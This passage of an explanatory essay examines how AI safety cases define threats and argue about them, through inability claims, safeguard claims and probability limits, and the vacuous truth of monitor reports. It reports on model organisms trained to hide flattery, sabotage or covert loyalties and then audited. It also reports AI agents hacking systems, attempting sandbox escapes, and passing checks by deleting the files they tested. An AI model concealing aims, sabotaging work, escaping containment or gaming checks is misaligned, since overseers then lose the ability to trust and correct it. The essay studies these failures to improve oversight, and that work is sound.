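x is a shutdown failure =df x is an event in which some copy of the model is still running ten minutes after an authorised operator orders it to stop.

This definition is consistent, and people with complete records could apply it. The new name also makes writers less likely to go back to talking about takeover. The definition doesn't cover the hospital whose staff can't work without the system, so the writer needs a separate term and claim for dependence. A safety case can use as many of these terms as it needs.

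### Testing "superintelligence"

Superintelligence, as defined earlier, is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. Without "nearly", the definition would be contradictory, because no system can far outperform a competent human at noughts and crosses, where two competent players always draw.

The word "humans" may introduce another contradiction. If the humans in the comparison may use any AI system, they can copy the superintelligence's own answers, and no system can far outperform people who do that. So the writer has to specify which tools the humans may use, for example by excluding any built after 2020.

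With these repairs, the definition passes the first test. It is still vague, since "far" and "nearly everything" have no exact boundaries, but many systems clearly fall on one side or the other. A chess program is not a superintelligence, while a system that did every job in a hospital, a bank and a physics laboratory ten times better than the staff would be a strong candidate.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

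Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a well-known argument that uses the concept. They reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. An AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

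Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Humans can reflect on their goals and give them up. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worthwhile. An AI system with far more general intelligence than humans should be able to question its goals too, so we would need new reasons to believe that its goal could be anything.

Suppose instead that we choose instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already play better than any human, and they endanger nobody because they consider only moves on the board. A dangerous one would have to work out that it could also win by seizing the electricity supply or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to consider actions outside the game already has something like general intelligence. They find it arbitrary to assume that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent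 but could not think that winning by better play is more honourable.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI system that wants to make paperclips can ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would usually keep that goal even after considering the alternative.

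In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung adds that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them. Dung also points to AI systems that learned to play video games and pursued whatever score their designers had set. Some became very good at collecting points through meaningless behaviour, such as moving in circles. He leaves open whether developers could train much broader abilities with just any goal.

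Häggström admits that his reply leaves one possibility open. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if whoever knows them has to act on them, then a superintelligence would give up its goal of making paperclips. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. But Dung argues that internalism is less reassuring than it looks, because if a machine said that killing is wrong and then calmly killed everyone, an internalist would conclude only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement.

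The replies are right that the argument needs only a system that does not change its goals, and that such a system could still think about them.

Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is both general enough to be dangerous and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection. This would make the concept incoherent only if the argument for AI risk required a system that cannot reflect, and it doesn't. They do show that the usual wording is ambiguous, but a writer can fix this by giving "superintelligence" one definition, such as "an AI system that can achieve almost any goal far better than humans can". The remaining dispute is whether such a system would keep a bad goal. Müller and Cannon allow that they may be wrong, and that instrumental AI could do very significant damage anyway.

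The phrase "can combine" also needs a careful definition. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the stronger claim that all pairings are almost equally likely. Evidence for the weaker claim does little to show how probable a bad goal is.

### Is general AI an illusion?

Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Taken at face value, this means that AGI seems to exist but doesn't. If that is correct, governments should not write rules as though someone had already built it, but the concept may still be coherent. A traveller who calls a distant lake a mirage knows what a lake is, and can walk over and check whether one is there.

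Humans do well at a wide range of tasks, so something can meet the condition for general intelligence. This is the best reply to the stronger claim that nothing could ever be generally intelligent. Whether a machine could meet the condition is a separate question about machines.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* criticizes the concept of AGI as vague, calling it "ill-defined". It also cites a poll in which 77% of experts preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll is evidence about the experts' priorities, but it doesn't show that the concept is vague, because people can reject a goal they understand very well.

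### Narayanan and Kapoor on intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially when we compare species, and cannot be measured on a single scale. They find it misleading to place mice, humans and superintelligent machines on one line, as a popular picture does. They think we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans have always increased by using tools.

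Intelligence doesn't fall on a single scale, but the concept of superintelligence doesn't require it to. Suppose we score humans and a machine separately on a thousand tasks. If the machine is far ahead on 990 of them, we can say it far outperforms humans at nearly everything without combining the scores into a single number. If it is ahead on 500 and behind on 500, we may have no good way to say which is more intelligent, but the machine is clearly not a superintelligence.

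Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events. To test this prediction, we have to know what outperforming them would look like. So the prediction is about what machines will be able to do, while their conceptual objection establishes that "intelligence" is vague, and neither shows that superintelligence is incoherent.

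Their proposal to talk about power is a good way to clarify the threat concept in many safety cases, though "power" also needs a more precise definition. For the hospital, the writer could list the systems the model can reach, the records it can alter and the people who can reverse the changes.

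## How threat concepts work inside a safety argument

After defining a threat, a writer makes a claim about it, and what has to exist depends on that claim. For example, "this model cannot help a novice attack a power station" requires a model to exist, but not an attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument for this kind of claim in detail. The template dates from a time when developers could mostly argue that their models were too weak to do serious damage, and it shows clearly which parts of such an argument have to be real.

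### The cyber inability template

The template uses an inability argument, which has to show that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from a control argument, that the safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm, and from a trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't.

The writer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to claims that test results can support directly. Some steps split a claim into parts, and the writer has to show that the parts cover the whole claim. Other steps replace a claim with one that is easier to check. For example, "the model is bad at finding flaws in real software" becomes "the model fails these flaw-finding test tasks", and the writer has to show that the tasks are similar enough to work on real software.

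The writer first splits the risk into risk models, which are short threat models made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power station. The AI model "uplifts" non-experts if it raises them to the level of a more skilled kind of attacker, at least a cybersecurity apprentice. Non-experts, apprentices and power stations all exist, but the attack need not, and if the argument is right, no non-expert could carry it out with this model's help.

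There are far too many combinations of attacker, method and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones, since a model that can't help with an easy attack probably can't help with a harder one.

The writer then chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a random string in a computer system and the model has to find it. One set tests whether the model can discover flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The exercises must run on real software, even though the attack on the power station remains hypothetical.

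Testers base the passing score on human results, ideally by giving the same exercises to actual non-experts and apprentices. If non-experts solve about 10 in 100 and apprentices about 40, a non-expert who solves 40 with the model's help has reached apprentice level. Testers can therefore measure uplift by comparison with apprentices, without having seen an AI-assisted attack. Goemans and colleagues warn that study volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical constraints.

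Finally, the writer chooses the test settings and reports the results. The model can work alone, with a human supervisor, or as an assistant to non-experts whose scores the testers compare with and without it. The model, the settings and the scores must all be real, so a developer can't use a score that it only expects the model to get. The developer also has to show that the testers drew out the model's best performance and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Even then, it is difficult to determine how much a model's failure on a test proves.

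The reasoning from the scores back up to the risk model has a simple structure. Let U(m) mean that the model m could uplift a non-expert, and T(m) that m reaches the passing score:

1. U(m) → T(m): if the model could uplift a non-expert, it would reach the passing score.
2. ¬T(m): it did not reach the passing score.
3. Therefore ¬U(m): it could not uplift a non-expert.

The argument is valid, and the second premise just reports the results. The first premise is about what would happen if the model had an ability that, according to the conclusion, it lacks. Nobody can check this by watching the model use the ability, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from showing that people who do well on the exercises are also good at finding flaws in real software.

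### Attacks unlike any before

Before listing any risk models, Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which do not. As of 2024, no language model had led to a novel attack, and they call it speculative whether any future model will.

Every attack must be either conventional or novel, and this needs no evidence because "novel" just means "not conventional". But that definition doesn't describe what a novel attack would look like, so testers can't write an exercise that stands in for one.

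For novel attacks, the template instead requires the developer to show that it watches for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues complained that one claim in a cyberattack template, that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, rested directly on evidence.

The missing argument would have to be roughly that if a novel attack occurs, the developer will notice it and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. That claim is about the developer's safeguards and leaves open what the model can do, so even this template for an inability argument relies on safeguards for attacks that nobody has seen. Goemans and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt the claim. The damage could happen faster than anyone can respond, developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and they can't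 withdraw it at all if people have already downloaded copies.

### Three forms of safety claim

Safety claims mostly take one of three logical forms:

| Claim | Formula | What has to exist | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system is not an F | ¬F(m) | The system m | Evidence that m is an F |
| If an F arises, the safeguards hold | ∀x(F(x) → S(x)) | The safeguards | An F that the safeguards fail to stop |
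| The probability of harm from F is below a limit | P(H) < ℓ | Neither an F nor any harm | Evidence that the probability is at or above the limit |

In the first row, F describes a kind of system, such as one "able to uplift a non-expert". The name m must refer to something, but the predicate F need not be true of anything. The claim can also be true if other systems are F. For example, this model may be unable to uplift non-experts even if a rival company's model can.

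In the second row, F is a kind of event, such as an attempt by a model to break out of its sandbox, and S(x) means that the safeguards stop x. The formula reads "for every x, if x is an F, then the safeguards stop x". It doesn't imply that any F will happen. If none does, the formula is true however bad the safeguards are, so a reader will want a stronger claim about what the safeguards would do.

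In the third row, H is the event that an F occurs and causes harm, and ℓ is the limit. F has to be definite enough that people could later agree on whether an F had occurred, even if nobody knows beforehand whether one will. Otherwise it is unclear which event the probability is for.

A single project can use several of these forms. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers, that Apollo will assess:

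- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use is that no attempt at subversion has occurred, so one attempt would refute it. The claim about detectable reasoning is that if a model reasoned its way to subversion, people could find out, which could be true even if no model ever does. The evidence for the first claim depends on the second, because if subversive reasoning were undetectable, finding no attempts in the records would be weak evidence that there were none.

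### Asking for an instance

A safety case can claim that a model is unable to turn a non-expert into an apprentice even if the developer has never shown the model doing this. In the same way, a doctor can tell a patient that she doesn't have measles even if she has never had it. If the developer could show the model doing this, the safety case's claim would be false. So a critic who says the safety case is about nothing without such a demonstration is asking the developer to refute it before the critic will take it seriously.

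A critic can reasonably ask for an example of a person or model solving the exercises. If none ever has, the exercises may be impossible, or the testers may have forgotten to hide the flags. An apprentice who solves them rules out both problems and gives the critic good reason to think that the exercises can detect the skill, even though nobody has built a dangerous model.

The inability claim is harder to support than the critic might suspect, because it is about what the model can do, and a model can have a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. Before a model's release, no outsider has used it to attack anything, so "nobody has attacked a power station with our model" is bound to be true and doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The developer needs the exercises to test for that.

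### An invented example: 2% times 10%

Goemans and colleagues note that the claims in their template are all-or-nothing, whereas a developer will be more confident of some than of others. They suggest giving each claim a probability and working out what follows. Suppose an argument needs five claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the argument is much less secure than any one of its claims. The remaining 23% is not the chance of disaster, since the model could be harmless even if one of the claims is false.

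We can also ask for the probability of the harm itself. Anthropic's *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* (2024) describes the ideal conclusion of a safety case as a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet evaluate AI risk reliably enough to compare it with one. They worried that a number would suggest more rigour than there was.

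Here is an invented example. A developer is considering the threat of a gang using its model to attack a hospital's software. Suppose this has never happened. The developer thinks there is a 2% chance that it happens in the next year, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail if it does. Then:

P(harm) = P(threat) × P(safeguards fail | threat) = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The vertical bar means "given". The developer's figure of 0.2% would meet a limit of 0.5%. But Buhl and colleagues' sketch allowed less than one in ten million per year for events with at least 1,000 deaths, and 0.2% is 20,000 times that. To meet that limit with the same safeguards, the developer would have to show that the chance of the threat arising is below one in a million, and it is hard to see what could show this about an event that has never happened.

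The 10% has to be the failure rate against this particular threat. Suppose the developer's monitoring misses only 1% of ordinary misuse. The developer can't use 1% in the calculation, because a gang that can carry out this attack is probably better than most people at hiding what it is doing.

If the threat is impossible, the probability of harm from it is zero, so the developer meets any limit above zero. But the developer can't calculate this by multiplying P(threat) by the probability that the safeguards fail given the threat, because the latter is defined by dividing by P(threat), which is zero.

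### Where the 2% comes from

Since there has never been an attack of this kind, the developer can't get the 2% by counting past ones. It can instead break the threat into steps that people know more about. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a gang tries to use this model against a hospital, a 10% chance that the model can then find a usable flaw, and a 50% chance that the gang uses the flaw before the hospital fixes it. Then:

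0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%

Police records are evidence of how often gangs attack hospitals, tests are evidence of whether the model can find flaws, and maintenance records show how quickly hospitals fix them. None of this evidence requires the whole threat to have occurred. But errors in the three figures also multiply, so if each figure should have been twice as high, the answer would be 16%. The calculation covers only one route to the attack, so the true figure is higher if the developer has missed another.

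The absence of attacks is also evidence, though weaker than it might seem. Suppose 50 comparable models have each been in use for a year without such an attack. If the chance of an attack were 10% per model per year, the probability of this clean record would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so we can more or less rule out 10%. But the probability would be about 36% if the chance were 2%, and about 95% if it were 0.1%, so we can't use the record to choose between those two figures. The record may also be weak evidence about a new model that is much more capable than the other 50.

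Experts have to estimate the rest using their judgement. They can take into account events that resemble part of the threat, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, but they may weigh this evidence very differently. If their estimates run from 0.5% to 8%, the probability of harm runs from 0.05% to 0.8%, so the developer may or may not meet its 0.5% limit. The writer should report this range, because a single figure of 0.2% would hide that the conclusion depends on which expert is right.

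If the developer put the probability of a successful attack in the first year at 0.2% and a critic put it at 10%, such an attack would be 50 times as likely on the critic's estimate, and readers should then give that estimate much more weight. The attack would not strictly refute the developer's estimate, since one-in-500 events do sometimes happen.

### Why developers move from inability to safeguards

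AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* calls its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. If the threshold is 40 out of 100 and a model scores 3, the testers could have made several mistakes and the conclusion would probably still be right. If the model scores 38, a slightly better prompt might push it past the threshold. Someone would also have to ask whether 40 was the right threshold, whether the exercises represent the real skill, and whether the model was holding back.

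Once a model is over the threshold, the claim that it is not an F is false. More tests and better arguments can't make it true, so the developer has to make a different claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A system with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A system that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Since the harms at the Critical level may have no precedent, a developer that waited for such a harm to occur before adding safeguards might be adding them after the first disaster.

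A developer doesn't need proof that its model is over the threshold before it changes its safety argument. In December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then applied its strictest controls to the model and extended its monitoring to all use of it with tools. The possibility was enough because an inability argument fails if the developer can't show that the model is not an F, even if nobody has shown that it is one.

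Tests can also miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during an internal trial in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. A safety case that rested only on those tests would have missed these failures.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally to calling a system safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. This seems too strict for a very weak system. A spreadsheet, for example, needs no safeguards against attacking a power station. But the comparison works for a system near the threshold, where the developer needs to be able to say what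 would prevent the harm.

### Safety cases for training

AISI's 2024 template and most of the early work were about whether to deploy a finished model. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* noted that risks were now emerging during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks earlier, is accordingly about whether to continue a training run.

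A pure inability argument is harder to write while training is still going on, because its formula, ¬F(m), contains a name for the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. Testers can examine the latest version, but the next version may be able to do more. A claim about safeguards avoids this problem because it can be general, such as the claim that containment will hold if any model from this training run tries to break out.

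The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make harmful attempts less likely, so it supports a claim of the first form, that the model is not one that attacks outsiders. Containment and monitoring support claims of the second form, about what happens if it tries. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the run, which should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

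The blogger thezvi doubts that all this would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he would most like developers to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if the safeguards stop it. This would also improve the safety case, because when a sandbox stops an attempted breakout, the threat has occurred and the safeguards have held, which is direct evidence for the conditional claim. A developer that records only successful breakouts can't tell whether its sandbox stopped other attempts or never faced any.

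AISI expects that safeguard arguments will usually still rely on some inability claims. For example, an argument that safeguards prevent misuse by humans also has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm intentionally. The containment claim "this model cannot get out of this sandbox" also has the form ¬F(m), where F is "able to get out of this sandbox". The claim is about a model in a particular setting, so a very capable model could still satisfy it if the sandbox were strong enough. OpenAI now tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach the live internet.

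Since the Hugging Face hack, the company has relied on several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still help. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, and a threat with a 2% chance of arising has only a 0.002% chance of getting through. But if whatever defeats one layer always defeats the other two, all three fail together 10% of the time and the chance is 0.2%, the same as with a single layer. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to look for anything that could defeat several layers at once, such as a stolen administrator password.

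## Safety claims that are true only because the threat is absent

A developer can truthfully say that its sandbox has stopped every model that tried to break out, even if no model has ever tried and the sandbox has a hole in it. In that case the claim is vacuously true, because "every F is G" is true whenever there are no Fs. The absence of instances matters for claims of this form, so a critic can reasonably ask for an instance.

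### Does "every F is G" imply that there is an F?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* describes a doctrine that began with Aristotle in the fourth century BC and relates four forms of sentence: "every S is P", "no S is P", "some S is P" and "some S is not P". On this doctrine, "every S is P" is true only if there are some Ss, and "every S is P" and "no S is P" cannot both be true, as Parsons explains in *Some Things that are Right with the Traditional Square of Opposition*.

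Modern logic drops that requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives the example of "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns", which modern logicians both accept as true. The nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole took "all S is P" to mean that nothing is both S and not P. Nothing is a hornless unicorn, because nothing is a unicorn. In symbols, the two sentences are:

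∀x(F(x) → G(x))

∀x(F(x) → ¬G(x))

A sentence with an arrow is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. If there are no Fs, the left side is never true, so neither formula can be false.

Here is how the two logics treat four reports about a monitor when there have been no sabotage attempts:

| Report | Aristotelian logic | Modern logic |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt was detected | False | True |
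| No attempt was detected | True | True |
| Some attempt was detected | False | False |
| Some attempt was not detected | True | False |

The last row sounds wrong, but less so if we reword the report as "not every attempt was detected". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians accepted for most of the square's history that sentences of this form are vacuously true when their subject is empty. So vacuous truth is older than modern logic, which only changed the sentences it applies to. *On the Aristotelian Square of Opposition* also shows that most logicians from Aristotle through the medieval period did consider empty terms, contrary to common belief.

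The modern reading suits safety rules, since "every fire in this building will set off the sprinklers" shouldn't need a fire to be true. But people who read "the monitor detected every attempt" in a report will usually assume there were attempts. The writer can prevent this misunderstanding by giving the number, as in "there were 12 attempts, and the monitor detected all 12".

### An invented example: 1,000 runs without sabotage

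Suppose a developer gives its model 1,000 programming tasks while a monitor checks for sabotage. Engineers then read all the code and establish that the model never attempted sabotage. The developer reports that the monitor detected every attempt, and a critic reports that it detected no attempt. Both reports are true because there were no attempts, so neither is evidence about how well the monitor detects sabotage.

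If there are no attempts, a monitor that detects 99% of attempts and one that detects none will both detect nothing, so their records cannot be used to tell which is better.

The runs are still evidence about the model. If it attempted sabotage in 0.3% of runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the model probably attempts sabotage on tasks like these less than 0.3% of the time. The developer can use this to argue that the model isn't a saboteur, but not that the monitor would catch one.

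In practice the engineers may not have time to read the code. If they don't, a lack of alerts from the monitor is evidence that the model is behaving well only if the developer can show that the monitor works.

The reader wants to know whether the monitor would detect an attempt if there were one. The claim that it would can be false even if nobody ever makes an attempt, just as a smoke alarm without a battery is faulty in a flat that never burns. The developer can support the claim by explaining how the monitor works and by staging attempts. If the monitor detects all of 20 staged attempts, its true detection rate is probably above 86%, at least for attempts like those, because a monitor with an 86% rate would have only about a 5% chance of detecting all 20 (0.86²⁰).

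### How chip designers detect empty passes

Hardware engineers met the same problem in model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a design to see whether it meets a specification. One common specification is that every request, for example to use a shared memory, is eventually followed by a grant:

AG(req → AF grant)

In the formula AG(request → AF grant), "AG" means "at every moment of every possible run", and "AF" means "sooner or later, however the run continues". The formula therefore requires that every request is eventually granted. If a wiring mistake means no component can send a request, the design passes, even if the engineers left out the part that grants requests.

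Beer and colleagues developed a method for detecting such passes, and Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended it to a much wider class of specifications. The basic idea is to spoil part of the specification and run the check again. We can replace "grant" with something that is never true:

AG(req → AF false)

No request can be satisfied under this specification, so a design passes only if it never sends one. If a design passes both this specification and the original, its original pass did not depend on granting requests.

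Engineers can also look for a witness, which is a run that meets the specification and contains a request. They have the model checker try to prove that no such run exists, and if one does, the checker returns it as a counterexample. *LASA* (2025), which applies language models to writing security specifications for chips, includes these results and reports that a vacuity check takes at most roughly the computation of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the specification. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend a vacuity check whenever engineers use a model checker.

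One witness run containing a request is enough for a chip, because the model checker has already examined every run and the engineers only need to know that requests can occur. Nobody can examine every way an AI system might attempt sabotage. A single detected attempt would prove that a monitor can catch some sabotage, but estimating how much it misses takes many attempts of different kinds.

The fault has also turned up in software that supervises AI agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines "gates", automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its task. Some gates passed when the file they were meant to check was missing, so an agent could finish a task by deleting the file. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of genuine references, so it never examined an invented case from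 a series of law reports that was not on the list.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 of these vacuous gates in 57 agent loops, in code that had already passed review. The count suggests that reviewers can easily overlook the fault, but it comes from the team's own code, so we can't infer from it how common the fault is elsewhere.

### Giving the auditors something to find

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase risk, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected the model if it were coherently misaligned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with these conclusions, largely because it already considered them likely, but it thought much of the evidence for the assessment's reliability was weak.

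One way to get better evidence is to train a model to have a known fault and see whether auditors can find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting the system that scores a model's answers during training, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

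This experiment gave the auditors a real hidden objective to find, so their success was not vacuous. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that one of their two main difficulties in auditing Claude Opus 4 was checking whether an audit had caught everything. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can investigate the same model repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts.

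Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach on a larger scale. They started with an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and chose 14 behaviours to plant, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents that described fictional tests in which a model had shown it.

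Many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would have made the auditors' task too easy. So the researchers trained them not to confess, again in two ways, bringing the total to 56 models. The researchers confirmed that every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

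The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied passages for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Some tools lowered the success rate. "Honesty steering", which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced it to 22.3%, partly because it caused models to report faults they did not have.

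The training methods mattered about as much as the tools. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so the results do not measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Anthropic did include harmless models in a blind test of a lightweight version of its pre-release audit. Researchers tested two ordinary models alongside three they had trained to sabotage the company during internal use, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the saboteurs to hide, so catching all three would be weak evidence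 that the audit could catch one that hides, but missing them would be a strong reason to distrust the audit.

Researchers can also give an unmodified model an opportunity to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. This addresses another vacuous claim, that a model has never abused its access, which is true of any model that has never had access. A model might behave well only because it recognises the simulation, so Souly and colleagues also examined how well the models could tell tests from real use.

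### Does a planted saboteur stand in for a real one?

Whether a planted instance falls under the same concept as the feared one depends on how the safety case defines the threat. The model that favours Russia shows its preference in policy discussions and seldom admits it. If a "secretly loyal model" is any model that behaves like this, the Russia-favouring model is a real one.

But on the definition given earlier, a schemer conceals an aim because revealing it would make the aim harder to achieve. The planted model may deny its loyalty only because researchers trained it to. A developer claiming that its audit would find schemers needs evidence about why this model conceals its loyalty before counting it as one.

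Sharing a concept is not enough either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used up to seven methods to plant each quirk and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. All versions of a quirk fall under the same concept, such as "model that brings up submarines", however they acquired it. If the concept were all that mattered, those versions should have been about equally easy to detect.

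An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Investigators using one identified the planted quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly from training data, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk.

The researchers also mixed some of the quirk data into a stage of the original training, which is probably closer to how a real fault would arise. The quirks in these models were usually among the hardest to find. Similarly, an alarm that quickly detects a burning chip pan may be slow to detect a smouldering mattress.

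Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on using current model organisms to judge such tools. Their own models had only about a billion parameters. Nobody knows whether deception in a much larger model would follow the same pattern as a preference for Italian food, but a developer can't assume that it wouldn't.

Planted behaviours could be unrealistically easy to find because training on a narrow subject leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they came from. Amplifying the average difference was often enough to expose the planted behaviour. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the fault, which may not exist for the model people are worried about.

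Planting a behaviour in a model can also make that behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 published model organisms that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of general conversation, these models scored only 85.7% as well as the original model.

Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models with cake, food and submarine quirks. They found that the "logit lens", a tool that reads off the words a model's intermediate calculations favour, worked better on the less damaged models. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. So we can't reduce the detection rate on the assumption that every planted fault is easier to find than a real one.

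Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism has kept its general abilities and that its answers and internal activity still look natural, as well as checking that it has the planted behaviour. By their count, all 11 earlier studies that they reviewed measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported how well the models could still hold a general conversation. They also suggest averaging the trained model's internal settings, or weights, with those of the original:

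new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the full effect of the training, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. A value in between may preserve most of the planted behaviour with less damage.

These differences can change the conclusion of a safety case. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden fault, and its audit finds nothing. If the audit detects 58% of such faults and never flags a harmless model, the probability of a fault falls to about 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the probability falls only to about 8%. The developer can't choose between these figures without knowing which planted models the real fault would resemble.

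Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows this about future models, and recommend testing on models trained in many different ways. A developer could then base its safety case on the lowest detection rate it found, although a real fault might be harder to detect than any planted one. The developer could instead claim only that the audit finds faults planted by certain methods. It would have good evidence for that claim, but would still need to argue that faults that arise on their own are no harder to find.

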